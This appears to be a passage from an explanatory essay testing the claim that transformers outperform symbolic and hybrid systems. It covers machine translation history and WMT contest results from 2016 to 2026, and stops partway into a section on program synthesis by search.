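# Why transformers outperformed symbolic and hybrid systems in translation, programming and mathematics

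## The claim and the kinds of system it compares

Translation between languages, program synthesis (producing a program automatically from examples, a formal specification or a description) and computer mathematics are among the oldest projects in artificial intelligence. For most of their history, researchers built systems for these tasks by hand, using dictionaries and grammars for translation, logic and search for program synthesis, and formula-rewriting procedures for mathematics. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a formula, using weights that determine how each position draws on the others. It learns these weights from data, without a hand-written grammar.

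Santoro, Lampinen and three colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind claimed in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that, when fully trained on translation, programming or mathematics, "transformers substantially outperform existing symbolic or hybrid models". A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit, human-written rules to discrete symbols. A hybrid system combines such rules, or a hand-built search, with components learned from data; researchers also call it neurosymbolic when the learned part is a neural network. "Fully trained" means trained or fine-tuned for the specific task. The qualifier matters because Santoro and colleagues thought that transformers that had only learned to predict internet text, and were then given a task description or a few examples, did such tasks no more than passably.

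Santoro and colleagues cite one work for each field. For translation, they cite Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), which a journal published in 2020. For programming, they cite *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) by Austin, Odena and colleagues. For mathematics, they cite Lample and Charton's *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), whose transformers beat Mathematica at some tasks. Mathematica is a computer algebra system, software that manipulates formulas using programmed algorithms. Santoro and colleagues add that this last comparison has caveats, and point to a critical review by Ernest Davis.

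These citations support a narrower claim than the sentence makes. The studies Stahlberg summarises compare neural translation with statistical translation, a method based on counting phrases, not with rule-based systems. Several of them date from 2016, before the transformer existed. Austin and colleagues mainly compare transformers of different sizes. They describe older synthesisers as systems for small special-purpose languages that mostly could not handle Python. Only the mathematics citation directly compares a transformer with a symbolic system, and it is the one with the caveat. The claim could still be right, and there is far more evidence now than in 2021, but it needs checking field by field.

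The claim also covers only "existing" systems, so it leaves open whether people could build better rule systems that transformers would not beat. Santoro and colleagues did not think the wins settled whether machines use symbols. They open their abstract by saying that machines had not yet matched the human ability to use them.

### One sentence, four kinds of system

"The cat chased the dog" translates into German as "Die Katze jagte den Hund." The word "den" marks the dog as the one chased. Changing one letter, to make it "der", would make the sentence mean that the dog chased the cat, because German lets the object come first. Researchers call keeping track of which item fills which role "variable binding".

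A symbolic system translates using rules that linguists wrote. To translate "The cat chased the dog" into German, it looks up each word in a dictionary, which gives "Hund" for "dog" and records that "Hund" is masculine. One grammar rule matches the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase and labels the parts subject, verb and object. Another rule gives a masculine direct object the article "den". The same rules translate "The dog chased the cat" as "Der Hund jagte die Katze". The system has no basis for translating a word missing from its dictionary or a construction for which nobody wrote a rule.

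A statistical system starts from a large collection of sentences with their human translations. It counts how often each English phrase lines up with each German one, and so finds "the dog" opposite "der Hund", "den Hund" and "dem Hund" in various proportions. Separate parts then score the candidates: a translation model built from those counts, a language model that rates how usual a string of German words is, and a model for word order. *Statistical Machine Translation for Indic Languages* (2023) names these parts as what neural systems lack. A search assembles candidates out of phrases and keeps the one with the highest total, roughly

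score(y) = λ₁h₁(x, y) + λ₂h₂(x, y) + …

where x is the English sentence, y a German candidate, each h the score from one part, and each λ a weight that engineers tune. Nothing in a plain phrase-counting system stands for who chased whom. It gets "den" right if strings like "jagte den Hund" are common enough in its German text.

A hybrid system might take the statistical output as a draft and correct it by rule. Suppose the draft translation of "The cat chased the dog" is "Die Katze jagte der Hund", because "der Hund" is the more common phrase. A hand-written rule finds the English object, checks the German article and changes "der" to "den". In program synthesis, hybrid systems often combine learned predictions with a hand-built search. Austin and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Balog and colleagues in which a network takes example inputs and outputs and predicts properties of the wanted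 program, such as which functions it will call. These predictions then guide a search over programs.

A neural system replaces the separate parts with one network that takes in the English and produces the German piece by piece. No one programs in the fact that "Hund" is masculine. If the network writes "den", that is because weights favouring "den" in such places made better predictions across a very large number of training sentences. Stahlberg stresses how simple the early working networks were compared with statistical systems, which used a very large number of engineered features.

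*Progress in Machine Translation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes translation passing through these stages roughly in order: rules, then methods based on stored examples and on statistics, then neural networks. At each step people decided less in advance and left more to the data. Statistical translation is hard to classify in a comparison of transformers with "symbolic or hybrid" systems. It has few hand-written grammar rules, but it combines a hand-designed search over discrete phrases with learned counts, which makes it a kind of hybrid. Stahlberg's review supports the 2021 claim about translation only if statistical translation counts as a hybrid.

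### How a transformer works and how engineers train it

Early translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. According to Stahlberg's history, Bahdanau and colleagues eased the problem in 2015 with attention, which weights all the source words afresh each time the network produces a target word. The transformer makes attention its main operation and applies it within each sentence as well as between the source and target sentences.

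The network first turns each word, or piece of a word (a token), into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, together with a signal for its place in the sequence. From each vector it computes three more by multiplying with learned tables of weights. These are the query, which stands roughly for the information a position needs; the key, for the kind of information a position holds; and the value, for the information itself. It then compares one position's query with every key, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once,

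Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of each vector. The product QKᵀ is large where a query and a key point the same way. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

For example, suppose the network has produced "Die Katze jagte" and is choosing the next word, and the scaled scores for "The", "cat", "chased", "the" and "dog" are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.73. The position receives a blend that is mostly the value for "dog", with a little of "chased", which may be enough to indicate that the next noun is masculine and names the animal chased. A transformer runs several such operations in parallel, passes each position's result through another small network, and repeats these steps over many layers. It then assigns a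 probability to every token in its vocabulary.

Stahlberg shows the attention weights from a real pre-transformer English–German translation network. When the network produces "ist", the weight falls heavily on "is". It learned to align words without being trained to, because this helped it translate.

Training runs in a loop:

1. Engineers feed the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to each possible next token. For translation the text is an English sentence plus the German so far.
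2. They compare this with the token that actually comes next. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p: about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half, zero for certainty.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and the training program nudges each weight the helpful way.
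4. They repeat this with more text, up to trillions of tokens for the largest networks.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(y | x) = ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x). No one supplies a rule of German, Python or calculus during this process.

A large language model is a transformer that has been trained with this loop on general text at very large scale. Its makers then usually train it further to follow instructions and to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. To specialise it, they train it further on examples of one task. Prompting takes fewer resources because it puts a few examples into the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

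Transformers do have some built-in structure. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that information at one position can direct attention to another, much as a program looks up an address in memory, and that such addressing is central to symbolic computing. On that view, transformers borrow a mechanism from the symbolic tradition, but it is a general-purpose one. The same design is used to choose German articles and to solve integrals, and it contains no facts about either.

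### Why people expected the opposite

The best-known statement of the view that intelligence needs explicit symbols is Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), expressions composed of symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which lets the system act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for a process the system can carry out. A general-purpose computer running the language LISP closely resembles such a system.

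Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including people, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical law, like the cell doctrine in biology, and allowed that it could be false.

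Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, reviews two observations that once supported the claim that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system: humans appeared to be such systems, and no other approach had done nearly as well. Newell included neural networks among the less successful approaches. The second observation no longer holds, and Rosenbloom treats the success of networks as a direct challenge to the necessity claim. It does not quite refute the claim, because Newell and Simon's wording allows the reply that a successful network will itself turn out to be a symbol system when someone analyses it. Rosenbloom takes a version of this route by redefining a symbol as any indivisible element distinct from the others, so that the nodes of a simple network qualify. This seems to weaken the hypothesis considerably, since symbols in this sense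 need not stand for anything.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about intelligence in general. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a specific reason to expect trouble from networks. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This ability to understand the same parts when they are recombined is called systematicity. Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, can learn any entry without the rest. Systematicity follows if sentences have parts and speakers know both the parts and the ways of arranging them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic in the same way, so thoughts must have parts too.

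On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, networks do not have representations with parts. A network is a set of units with connections of varying strength, and having a unit for one thing implies nothing about which other units it has. Someone could build a network with a unit for John-as-lover and no related unit for John-as-beloved. It would have the first thought but not the second, a gap that human minds do not show. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but they argued that the symbol system would then be the explanation and the network would be a description of the hardware. The abstract of *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the challenge, presents the dilemma that a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and is no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

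The weak point in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, at least with hindsight, is the step from what an architecture guarantees to what a trained network does. They showed that nothing in a network's design forces it to be systematic, but training could still make it so. They could answer that systematicity in humans looks like a law and not a lucky result of practice, and that a law calls for an explanation in the architecture. For years experiments supported them. Griffiths and colleagues cite work in which networks, including newer architectures, failed to generalise systematically even after training on perfectly systematic data. They find that large language models do much better, though still with gaps.

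Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the mind, and a program can translate well without resembling one. Still, anyone persuaded by them would have expected translation, programming and mathematics to be the last areas where networks overtook symbolic systems, because each consists largely of recombining known parts under strict rules. A list of solved integrals is of little use to someone facing a new one, and programming languages are among the purest symbolic systems people have made.

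### Three senses of "using symbols"

Whether the wins show that transformers use symbols depends on which of three things one means.

The weakest is rule-like behaviour, which means that a system's outputs fit the rule on new cases, whatever produces them. For the German example, a tester would swap the animals, put in rare nouns, lengthen the sentence, and check whether the article still matches the object. Santoro and colleagues also judge symbol use mainly by behaviour, but by a much broader range of it than rule-following. They warn against requiring perfection, since adults in one experiment scored only 70 to 90 per cent on recombination problems in a fairly simple domain. A big enough phrase book can pass a weak test of this kind, so the test's value depends heavily on how different its items are from the training data.

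To say that a network has rule-like structure inside it is to make a claim about mechanism. In this example, the claim is that the network has something that stands for "object of the verb", separate from whatever stands for "dog", and that changing it changes the article. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about mechanism in this sense. Correct outputs cannot settle the question, since different mechanisms can give the same answers. Griffiths and colleagues similarly distinguish the problem a system solves from the process by which it solves it. They hold that symbolic descriptions fit the problem, while networks approximate the solution by other means. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) supports a middle position. It reports symbolic structure in the representations of a wide range of networks, but argues that they implement symbol systems only approximately.

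The third sense is the use of outside notation and tools. Someone who cannot divide 7,956 by 34 in their head can do it on paper, and the paper is part of the method. Santoro and colleagues describe a similar case in transformers, which struggle to learn division from problems and answers alone, even with millions of examples. But a pretrained model with a "virtual notepad" and 200 detailed demonstrations of long division got 80 per cent of new problems right. Notation and tools are also part of the method when a model writes a chain of thought or calls a code interpreter, a computer algebra system or a proof checker (software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules).

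A transformer's success with external notation is weak evidence about its internal structure. It also complicates the comparison with hybrid systems. A transformer that calls a proof checker combines a learned component with hand-written rules, so it is a hybrid by the definition above, and its success doesn't show that transformers outperform hybrids. Training blurs the distinction further. Griffiths and colleagues note that developers now use symbolic verifiers to train language models to reason, so a model that runs without any tool might still have gained part of its skill from one.

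### What can make a comparison unfair

Even in the plainest sense, where only the outputs count, a contest between a transformer and a rule-based program can mislead.

- The two sides may have unequal data or computing. In the studies Stahlberg collects, neural translation is much better than statistical translation when there is enough training text, and worse when there is little. Two language pairs can therefore have opposite winners. Computing is harder to equalise, because a rule-based system uses up years of expert labour and a transformer uses up electricity.
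- The transformer may have seen the test items in training. A model trained on much of the web may have met the answers along with the questions. Austin and colleagues checked their programming problems for this and found little overlap, but not every benchmark comes with such a check. A rule-based program has no training text to contaminate, though its authors can tune the rules to a test they know.
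- Someone may have chosen the tasks to suit one side. Describe a program in English and ask for Python, and a synthesiser that expects a logical specification in its own small language cannot even enter. The bias can run the other way: Stahlberg notes a 2016 result in which specialised symbolic models beat neural ones at conversions where input and output keep the same order.
- The score may measure the wrong thing. A program can share most of its text with a correct solution and still crash, so Austin and colleagues ran the code instead. But they counted a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed three tests, and often only one or two did. That is a reasonable measure for a user who can run the tests, and a flattering one for a user who gets a single answer.

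## Human-judged contests in machine translation

The annual WMT contest provides the longest record of different kinds of translation system competing on the same texts. It began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and kept the abbreviation when it became a conference in 2016. Each year the organisers collect recent texts, mostly news articles at first, and have people translate them. Entrants receive only the originals and submit their systems' translations. The organisers add translations from popular online services, and people judge the results. Because the texts and their human translations are new, they are unlikely to be in a system's training data.

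### How judges and BLEU score a translation

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee et al., 2016) describes how judges compared the competing systems. A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation of it and the outputs of five anonymous systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons, or more when several systems produced the same sentence. The judges, mostly researchers from the competing teams, supplied 569,287 comparisons.

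The organisers used TrueSkill, a method first devised for rating video-game players, to turn the judgements into a score for each system. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of the judgements and dropped the top and bottom 2.5 per cent of each system's ranks. They then grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped into clusters and treated the systems in each cluster as tied.

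The organisers needed that many comparisons because single verdicts are unreliable. They measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is how often two judges agreed and P(E) how often they would agree by chance. Zero means chance and one means perfect agreement. For English to Czech, kappa was 0.38 between judges and only 0.44 when one judge met the same comparison twice.

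Developers cannot hire judges every time they change a program, so they rely on automatic scores. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how much of a system's output also appears, word for word, in a human reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of single words that match, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the shares of matching runs of two, three and four words, counted over the whole test set. Then

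BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

where BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. People usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU can give a mistranslation and a good paraphrase the same score. If the reference is "Die Katze jagte den Hund.", one system might write "Die Katze jagte der Hund.", with the wrong article, and another "Die Katze verfolgte den Hund.", which is correct but uses a different verb for chasing. Counting the full stop as a word, each output matches the reference on five of six single words, three of five pairs, one of four triples and no run of four. This does little harm when the competing systems make similar word choices, but a lot when one system's choices differ from the rest.

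### TectoMT and Chimera

Žabokrtský and colleagues at Charles University in Prague built TectoMT, a transfer system. Such a system converts the source sentence into an abstract structure, converts that into a corresponding structure for the target language, and produces a sentence from it. To translate "The cat chased the dog" into Czech, TectoMT goes roughly as follows:

1. **Analysis.** The program labels each word with its part of speech and dictionary form and parses the sentence into a tree, with "chased" at the top and "cat" and "dog" below it as subject and object. It then reduces this to a deep-syntax tree, which has nodes only for words with content: "chase", "cat" and "dog". The articles lose their nodes. The information in function words and endings survives as labels, such as past tense on "chase".
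2. **Transfer.** The program replaces "chase" with "honit", "cat" with "kočka" and "dog" with "pes". The subject label becomes the Czech nominative case and the object label the accusative. The shape of the tree usually stays the same.
3. **Synthesis.** The program orders the words and works out their endings. "Pes" in the accusative is "psa". A Czech past-tense verb agrees with its subject, and "kočka" is feminine, so "honit" becomes "honila". The result is "Kočka honila psa."

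For "The dog chased the cat", the same steps give "Pes honil kočku", where all three words have changed form. A system that counts phrases can produce these forms only if they appeared in its training text, and in a heavily inflected language like Czech, the form it needs is often missing. TectoMT can build the missing form. Its developers designed only the set of structures and the order of the stages by hand. They trained the parser on annotated sentences and used statistical models to choose among candidate words, so TectoMT was not a purely symbolic system.

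*Chimera – Three Heads for English-to-Czech Translation* (Bojar, Rosa and Tamchyna, 2013) describes a system that combined TectoMT with two other programs. TectoMT first translated the text, and Chimera extracted pairs of matching phrases from the result. Moses, a widely used phrase-based system, could then choose between these and the phrases it had learned from ordinary training data. Depfix, a rule-based corrector, parsed the output and repaired errors such as a verb that disagreed with its subject or a missing negation. Czech was well suited to this hybrid, which contained a good deal of hand-built linguistics, and Chimera came first or shared first place in English to Czech in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

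### The 2016 contest

Neural systems overtook it in 2016. The table gives some of the official results from Bojar and colleagues. Scores can be compared only within the same translation direction.

| Direction | System | Kind | Human score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | University of Edinburgh | Neural | 0.59 | 1 |
| | New York and Montreal | Neural | 0.43 | 2 |
| | Johns Hopkins | Phrase-based | 0.34 | 3 |
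| | Chimera | Hybrid | 0.30 | 4 |
| | TectoMT | Deep-syntax transfer | −0.03 | 8 |
| English to Russian | PROMT | Rule-based | 0.79 | 1 |
| | Poznań and Edinburgh | Phrase-based with neural scoring | 0.30 | 2 |
| | University of Edinburgh | Neural | 0.26 | 2 |
| | New York and Montreal | Neural | 0.10 | 3 |

TectoMT's eighth place was a ranking by cluster, and clusters hold several systems each. It ranked 16th of the 20 individual systems. Ten of the 20 were entries from a separate exercise in adjusting the settings of a statistical system, and TectoMT was ninth among the other ten. Chimera lost to two neural systems and a phrase-based one, so its deep trees and correction rules no longer put it ahead even among non-neural systems. *CUNI-LMU Submissions in WMT2016: Chimera Constrained and Beaten* describes that year's entry. "Constrained" means that it used only the training data that the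 organisers supplied.

In Russian, by contrast, the sole winner was PROMT, a Russian company that had sold rule-based translation software since the 1990s. The organisers' slides, WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), call it the winner "by a wide margin".

Bojar and colleagues plotted each system's human score against its BLEU score and found that rule-based systems such as PROMT scored lower on BLEU than their human scores would predict. They concluded that "a fair comparison of systems of different kinds cannot rely on automatic scores". The likely cause is the one in the cat example. Phrase-based systems learn their wording from the same sort of human translations that serve as references, and their developers often tune them to raise BLEU, whereas a rule-based system takes its wording from a dictionary. Comparing rules with networks on BLEU alone is therefore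 likely to underrate the rules, which is a reason to put more weight on WMT's human rankings than on the far more numerous BLEU comparisons in the research literature.

PROMT's rule-based system did not repeat its English-to-Russian win in two other contests. From Russian to English it shared eighth place out of ten. From English to German it tied with five others in the fifth cluster, including Cambridge's entry, a combination of neural and phrase-based translation by Stahlberg and colleagues. Neural systems did worst against rules where they had the least training text, which may explain part of the pattern. The organisers supplied about two million sentence pairs for Russian, apart from a list of Wikipedia headlines, compared with about four and a half million for German and 51 million for Czech. Translating into Russian also requires correct case endings and agreement, which rules handle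 well, while translating into English requires little of either.

The win did not last. In 2018 PROMT entered a neural system and a hybrid in which a neural network rewrote the rule-based engine's output. Molchanov (2018) reported in *PROMT Systems for WMT 2018 Shared Translation Task* that both clearly outperformed the rule-based engine alone.

The neural systems of 2016 were recurrent networks with attention added, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Edinburgh's system won outright in four translation directions, tied for first in three and tied for second behind PROMT in one. So in translation, hand-built structure lost its lead about a year before the transformer existed. If Santoro and colleagues' claim is read as an explanation, it credits the transformer with a victory that recurrent networks had already largely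 won.

Companies adopted neural translation at about the same time. Google began replacing its phrase-based service with a recurrent network in September 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that people comparing the two on isolated simple sentences found about 60 per cent fewer errors in the new system's translations. SYSTRAN, which had sold rule-based translation since the late 1960s, announced neural systems the same year.

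### What the transformer added

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on data from WMT's 2014 contest. It scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, about two points above the best earlier result, which came from an ensemble of networks. It also took far less computing to train. No human judges took part, but BLEU's bias against rule-based systems matters little here because all the systems compared were neural networks trained on the same text.

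Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer on parsing, which bears more directly on symbolic methods. Parsing a sentence means dividing it into nested phrases, the kind of structure that linguists had long written grammars to describe. The team treated parsing as translation from English into strings of words and labelled brackets, and trained a small transformer on about 40,000 sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. This general-purpose network scored 91.3 on a measure that combines the share of its phrases that were correct with the share of the correct phrases that it found. The Berkeley parser, a standard program built on an explicit grammar with learned probabilities, scored 90.4. A hybrid by Dyer and colleagues, a neural network designed to open and close phrases as explicit operations, scored slightly higher than the transformer, at 91.7.

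Czech again provides the clearest case of human judges evaluating transformers. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel et al., 2020) describes CUBBITT, a transformer that ranked first in English-to-Czech translation at WMT 2018. Žabokrtský, Popel and Bojar, who between them had worked on TectoMT and Chimera, helped develop it. The Prague group had dropped the deep syntactic trees and put its effort into training data. It used back-translation, in which a second network translates ordinary Czech text into English to create extra sentence pairs, and trained CUBBITT on alternating blocks of genuine and artificial pairs. In a blind test, judges who saw the surrounding text rated CUBBITT better than a professional agency at preserving the meaning of news articles, but found the agency's translations more fluent.

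The results of human-judged contests depend on how much of the text the judges see. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compared human and machine translations from Chinese to English, and found that professional translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. WMT has since moved to judging whole documents.

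### Large language models, 2024 to 2026

In the WMT24 general machine translation contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, did best in most language pairs against systems that teams had built for translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

The 2025 contest had 60 systems, and 24 of them were language models and online services whose output the organisers collected. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a program that estimates difficulty to select harder documents. For most pairs, professional annotators marked the faulty parts of each translation and then scored it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs, and the human reference translations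 reached the top cluster in only six of 15, probably because of the quality of the references as well as that of the machines. The best systems still struggled with non-standard input, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

In 2025, as in 2016, automatic scores disagreed with human judgments. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, yet human judges placed it well below the leaders. This time the comparison was between neural systems, with no rule-based system involved.

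WMT (2026) held its latest conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. It set 23 translation directions and added instructions to the texts, such as a glossary to follow or a tone to adopt. It planned for people to evaluate nearly every entry by direct comparison, with fewer judgements for weaker systems as the evaluation went on. The findings paper by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale* after this method. The entries have little in common with TectoMT. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes how the University of Amsterdam's team asked a language model for a translation, asked it again for a better one, and had a model choose between pairs of candidates.

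Two automatic evaluations give a rough idea of how the systems rank. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that a language-model judge ranked two purpose-built entries, Wayfinder and Lumen, near the top along with the general-purpose GPT 5.5, and small open models near the bottom. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had language models grade translations of most of the 2026 test set from 0 to 100. Several large reasoning models scored about 90, while three commercial translation services scored between 51 and 67. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. A different judge rated it almost level with two other models.

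*Hy-MT3* also reports how well automatic scores agreed with WMT's human judges in 2026. BLEU's correlation with human judgements of individual passages was 0.57, against 0.74 for the best language-model judges. For rankings of whole systems, the gap was much smaller, 0.89 against 0.92. BLEU probably does well there because the entrants are now mostly systems of the same kind. In 2016 its rankings were unreliable because the entrants included both rule-based and statistical systems.

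### Why the rules lost

Word choice depends on more context than anyone can list. In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen here, a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens. Bar-Hillel thought no program could have such knowledge. Nobody has written it all down as rules, but a network trained on a lot of text learns much of it, because the surrounding words help predict the translation.

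Rule systems have the same trouble with much more ordinary words. Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Scale*, built a system that translates Polish into Silesian, a closely related language of southern Poland, using 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules. In the Polish sentence for "Your father worries too much", it misread "martwi" ("worries") as "the dead", which has the same spelling. Kulik and colleagues say more rules could fix such cases, and that they have not estimated how many remain or how long the work would take. Each fix also applies to every other sentence that fits its pattern, so the rule-writer has to check that it breaks nothing else.

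Errors also pass down a pipeline. If TectoMT's parser wrongly labels "dog" as the subject, the transfer step will give it the nominative case and the synthesis step will make the verb agree with it, producing a well-formed Czech sentence with the wrong meaning. The Silesian system has eight modules. If each handled 95 per cent of sentences correctly and no later module repaired an earlier error, only about 66 per cent of sentences would come through intact (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A neural system has internal stages too, but training adjusts them all together to improve the final translation, and no stage has to pass on a single parse that the next must accept.

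Neural models have outscored a rule-based system even on Esperanto, whose inventor designed it to be regular. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) compared Apertium, an open-source rule-based platform, with several neural systems on ChrF++, a score based on overlapping strings of characters and words. From Esperanto to English, Apertium scored 47.0 and the best neural model 67.3. From English to Esperanto, the scores were 50.8 and 60.0. Even a very small transformer trained from scratch, with 17.4 million parameters, beat Apertium in every direction that Apertium covers. An overlap score may underrate rule-based systems, as BLEU did in 2016, but the 20-point gap from Esperanto to English is large. This suggests that irregular grammar was never the main problem for rule-based translation. Regular grammar makes word endings predictable, but a system must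 still choose the word a fluent writer would use from several possible ones.

### Where rules still compete

A network needs text to learn from, and most of the world's languages have little. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems trained on increasing amounts of text. With about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. With the full 386 million, the neural system scored higher. Rule-based systems need no parallel text, but someone who knows both languages must spend a lot of time writing the rules.

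On Silesian, Kulik and colleagues found that their rules beat every other system on two of three test sets. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Test | Rules | GPT-5.4 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to Silesian, literary texts | 10.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Polish to Silesian, community translations | 36.7 | 20.0 | 21.8 |
| Polish to Silesian, a long-public benchmark | 14.9 | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| Silesian to Polish, community translations | 31.7 | 41.1 | 38.3 |

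Kulik and colleagues suspect that Google's system was trained on the public benchmark. They wrote the rules and compiled the literary test, which is a reason to trust that row less, but other people compiled the second test, which has the widest margin. They ran GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. No human judges scored the output. If BLEU still underrates rule-based systems, the rულes' real lead is larger than the table shows.

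The rules can make a translation sound more natural. Translated word for word, "machine-translating system" becomes "systym przekłŏdajōncy maszinowo", which a Silesian speaker would understand but seldom say. One rule recognises a noun followed by this kind of participle and rewrites it with a relative clause, giving "systym, co przekłŏdŏ maszinowo" ("system that machine-translates"). Google's system seems to go through English and so loses information that Polish and Silesian both mark on the verb. When it translated "I'll bring the kids", it put the verb in the wrong person.

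The Silesian study also used its rule-based system to create training data. Kulik and colleagues ran the system in reverse to translate Silesian sentences into Polish, had a professional translator correct the results, and fine-tuned a small transformer on the 22,783 pairs. The transformer beat GPT-5.4 and Google Translate on the first two tests, but it did not beat the rule-based system. Adding about 78,000 noisier pairs cut the transformer's score on the community test from 26.3 to 6.2. When clean text is this scarce, a rule-based system can be worth building for the training data it helps produce.

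Some languages have almost no text for language models to learn from. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) cites earlier results in which language models without outside help scored near zero on Kalamang, a very small language of Indonesia. Researchers have tried to improve on this by putting a grammar book into the model's input. The 2026 WMT contest included three smaller European languages, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Its programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists a rule-based entry for Northern Sámi that Flammie Pirinen built with Apertium by combining existing dictionaries and rules.

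However, the range of languages where rules have a chance is shrinking. *Hy-MT3* reports results for 64 lower-resource languages paired with English. Tencent's previous model, which did not cover these languages, scored 68 out of 100, and the new one, which does, scored 93. These scores also call for caution, because the texts come from the same public benchmark that Kulik and colleagues suspected of leaking into training data. The graders were language models, which Kulik and colleagues refused to use for Silesian because such models may be unreliable in languages with little text. *Hy-MT3* also omits Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi from its results for the WMT test set. So the languages where rules have the best chance are also those where automatic evidence against rules is weakest and human judges are hardest to find.

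Even with perfect judges, rankings alone would not show why one system beat another, because the finished systems differ in many ways at once. Edinburgh's 2016 entry, unlike Chimera, used a neural network, but its team had also trained it on large amounts of back-translated news, so the ranking does not show how much each contributed to its lead. No recent WMT contest has compared transformers with a comparably funded rule-based system in a major language, because the companies that could have paid for one had moved to neural networks. PROMT's English–Russian system, which had decades of work behind it, won the last contest before the field made that change.

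## Benchmarks in program writing

Anyone can run a program and see whether it gives the right output, so benchmarks for program writing avoid most of the problems that BLEU caused in translation. But symbolic synthesisers and transformers usually start from different descriptions of the task, so few tests suit both.

### Synthesis by search

A symbolic synthesiser needs a small programming language, a specification of what the program must do, and a way to search the programs the language allows. Suppose the language has five functions on lists of numbers: *first*, *last*, *sort*, *reverse* and *drop-last*, which removes the final item. The specification is two examples: [3, 1, 2] must give 2, and [5, 9, 4] must give 5.

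The synthesiser first tries single functions. It discards *last*, which gives 2 on the first list but 4 instead of 5 on the second. No other single function or chain of two fits both examples. It then tries chains of three and finds "sort, drop the last item, take the last item", which gives 2 and 5. This program returns the second-largest number. A user who wanted the median could have typed the same two examples, and would get a wrong answer on a list of five.

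This method is slow for longer programs because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 20 one-argument functions, there are 20⁸ chains of eight calls, or 25.6 billion. A computer that tests a million a second needs about seven hours to test them all. Each further call multiplies the work by 20, so chains of ten take about four months. Real programs also have variables, branches and loops, which add more choices at every step.

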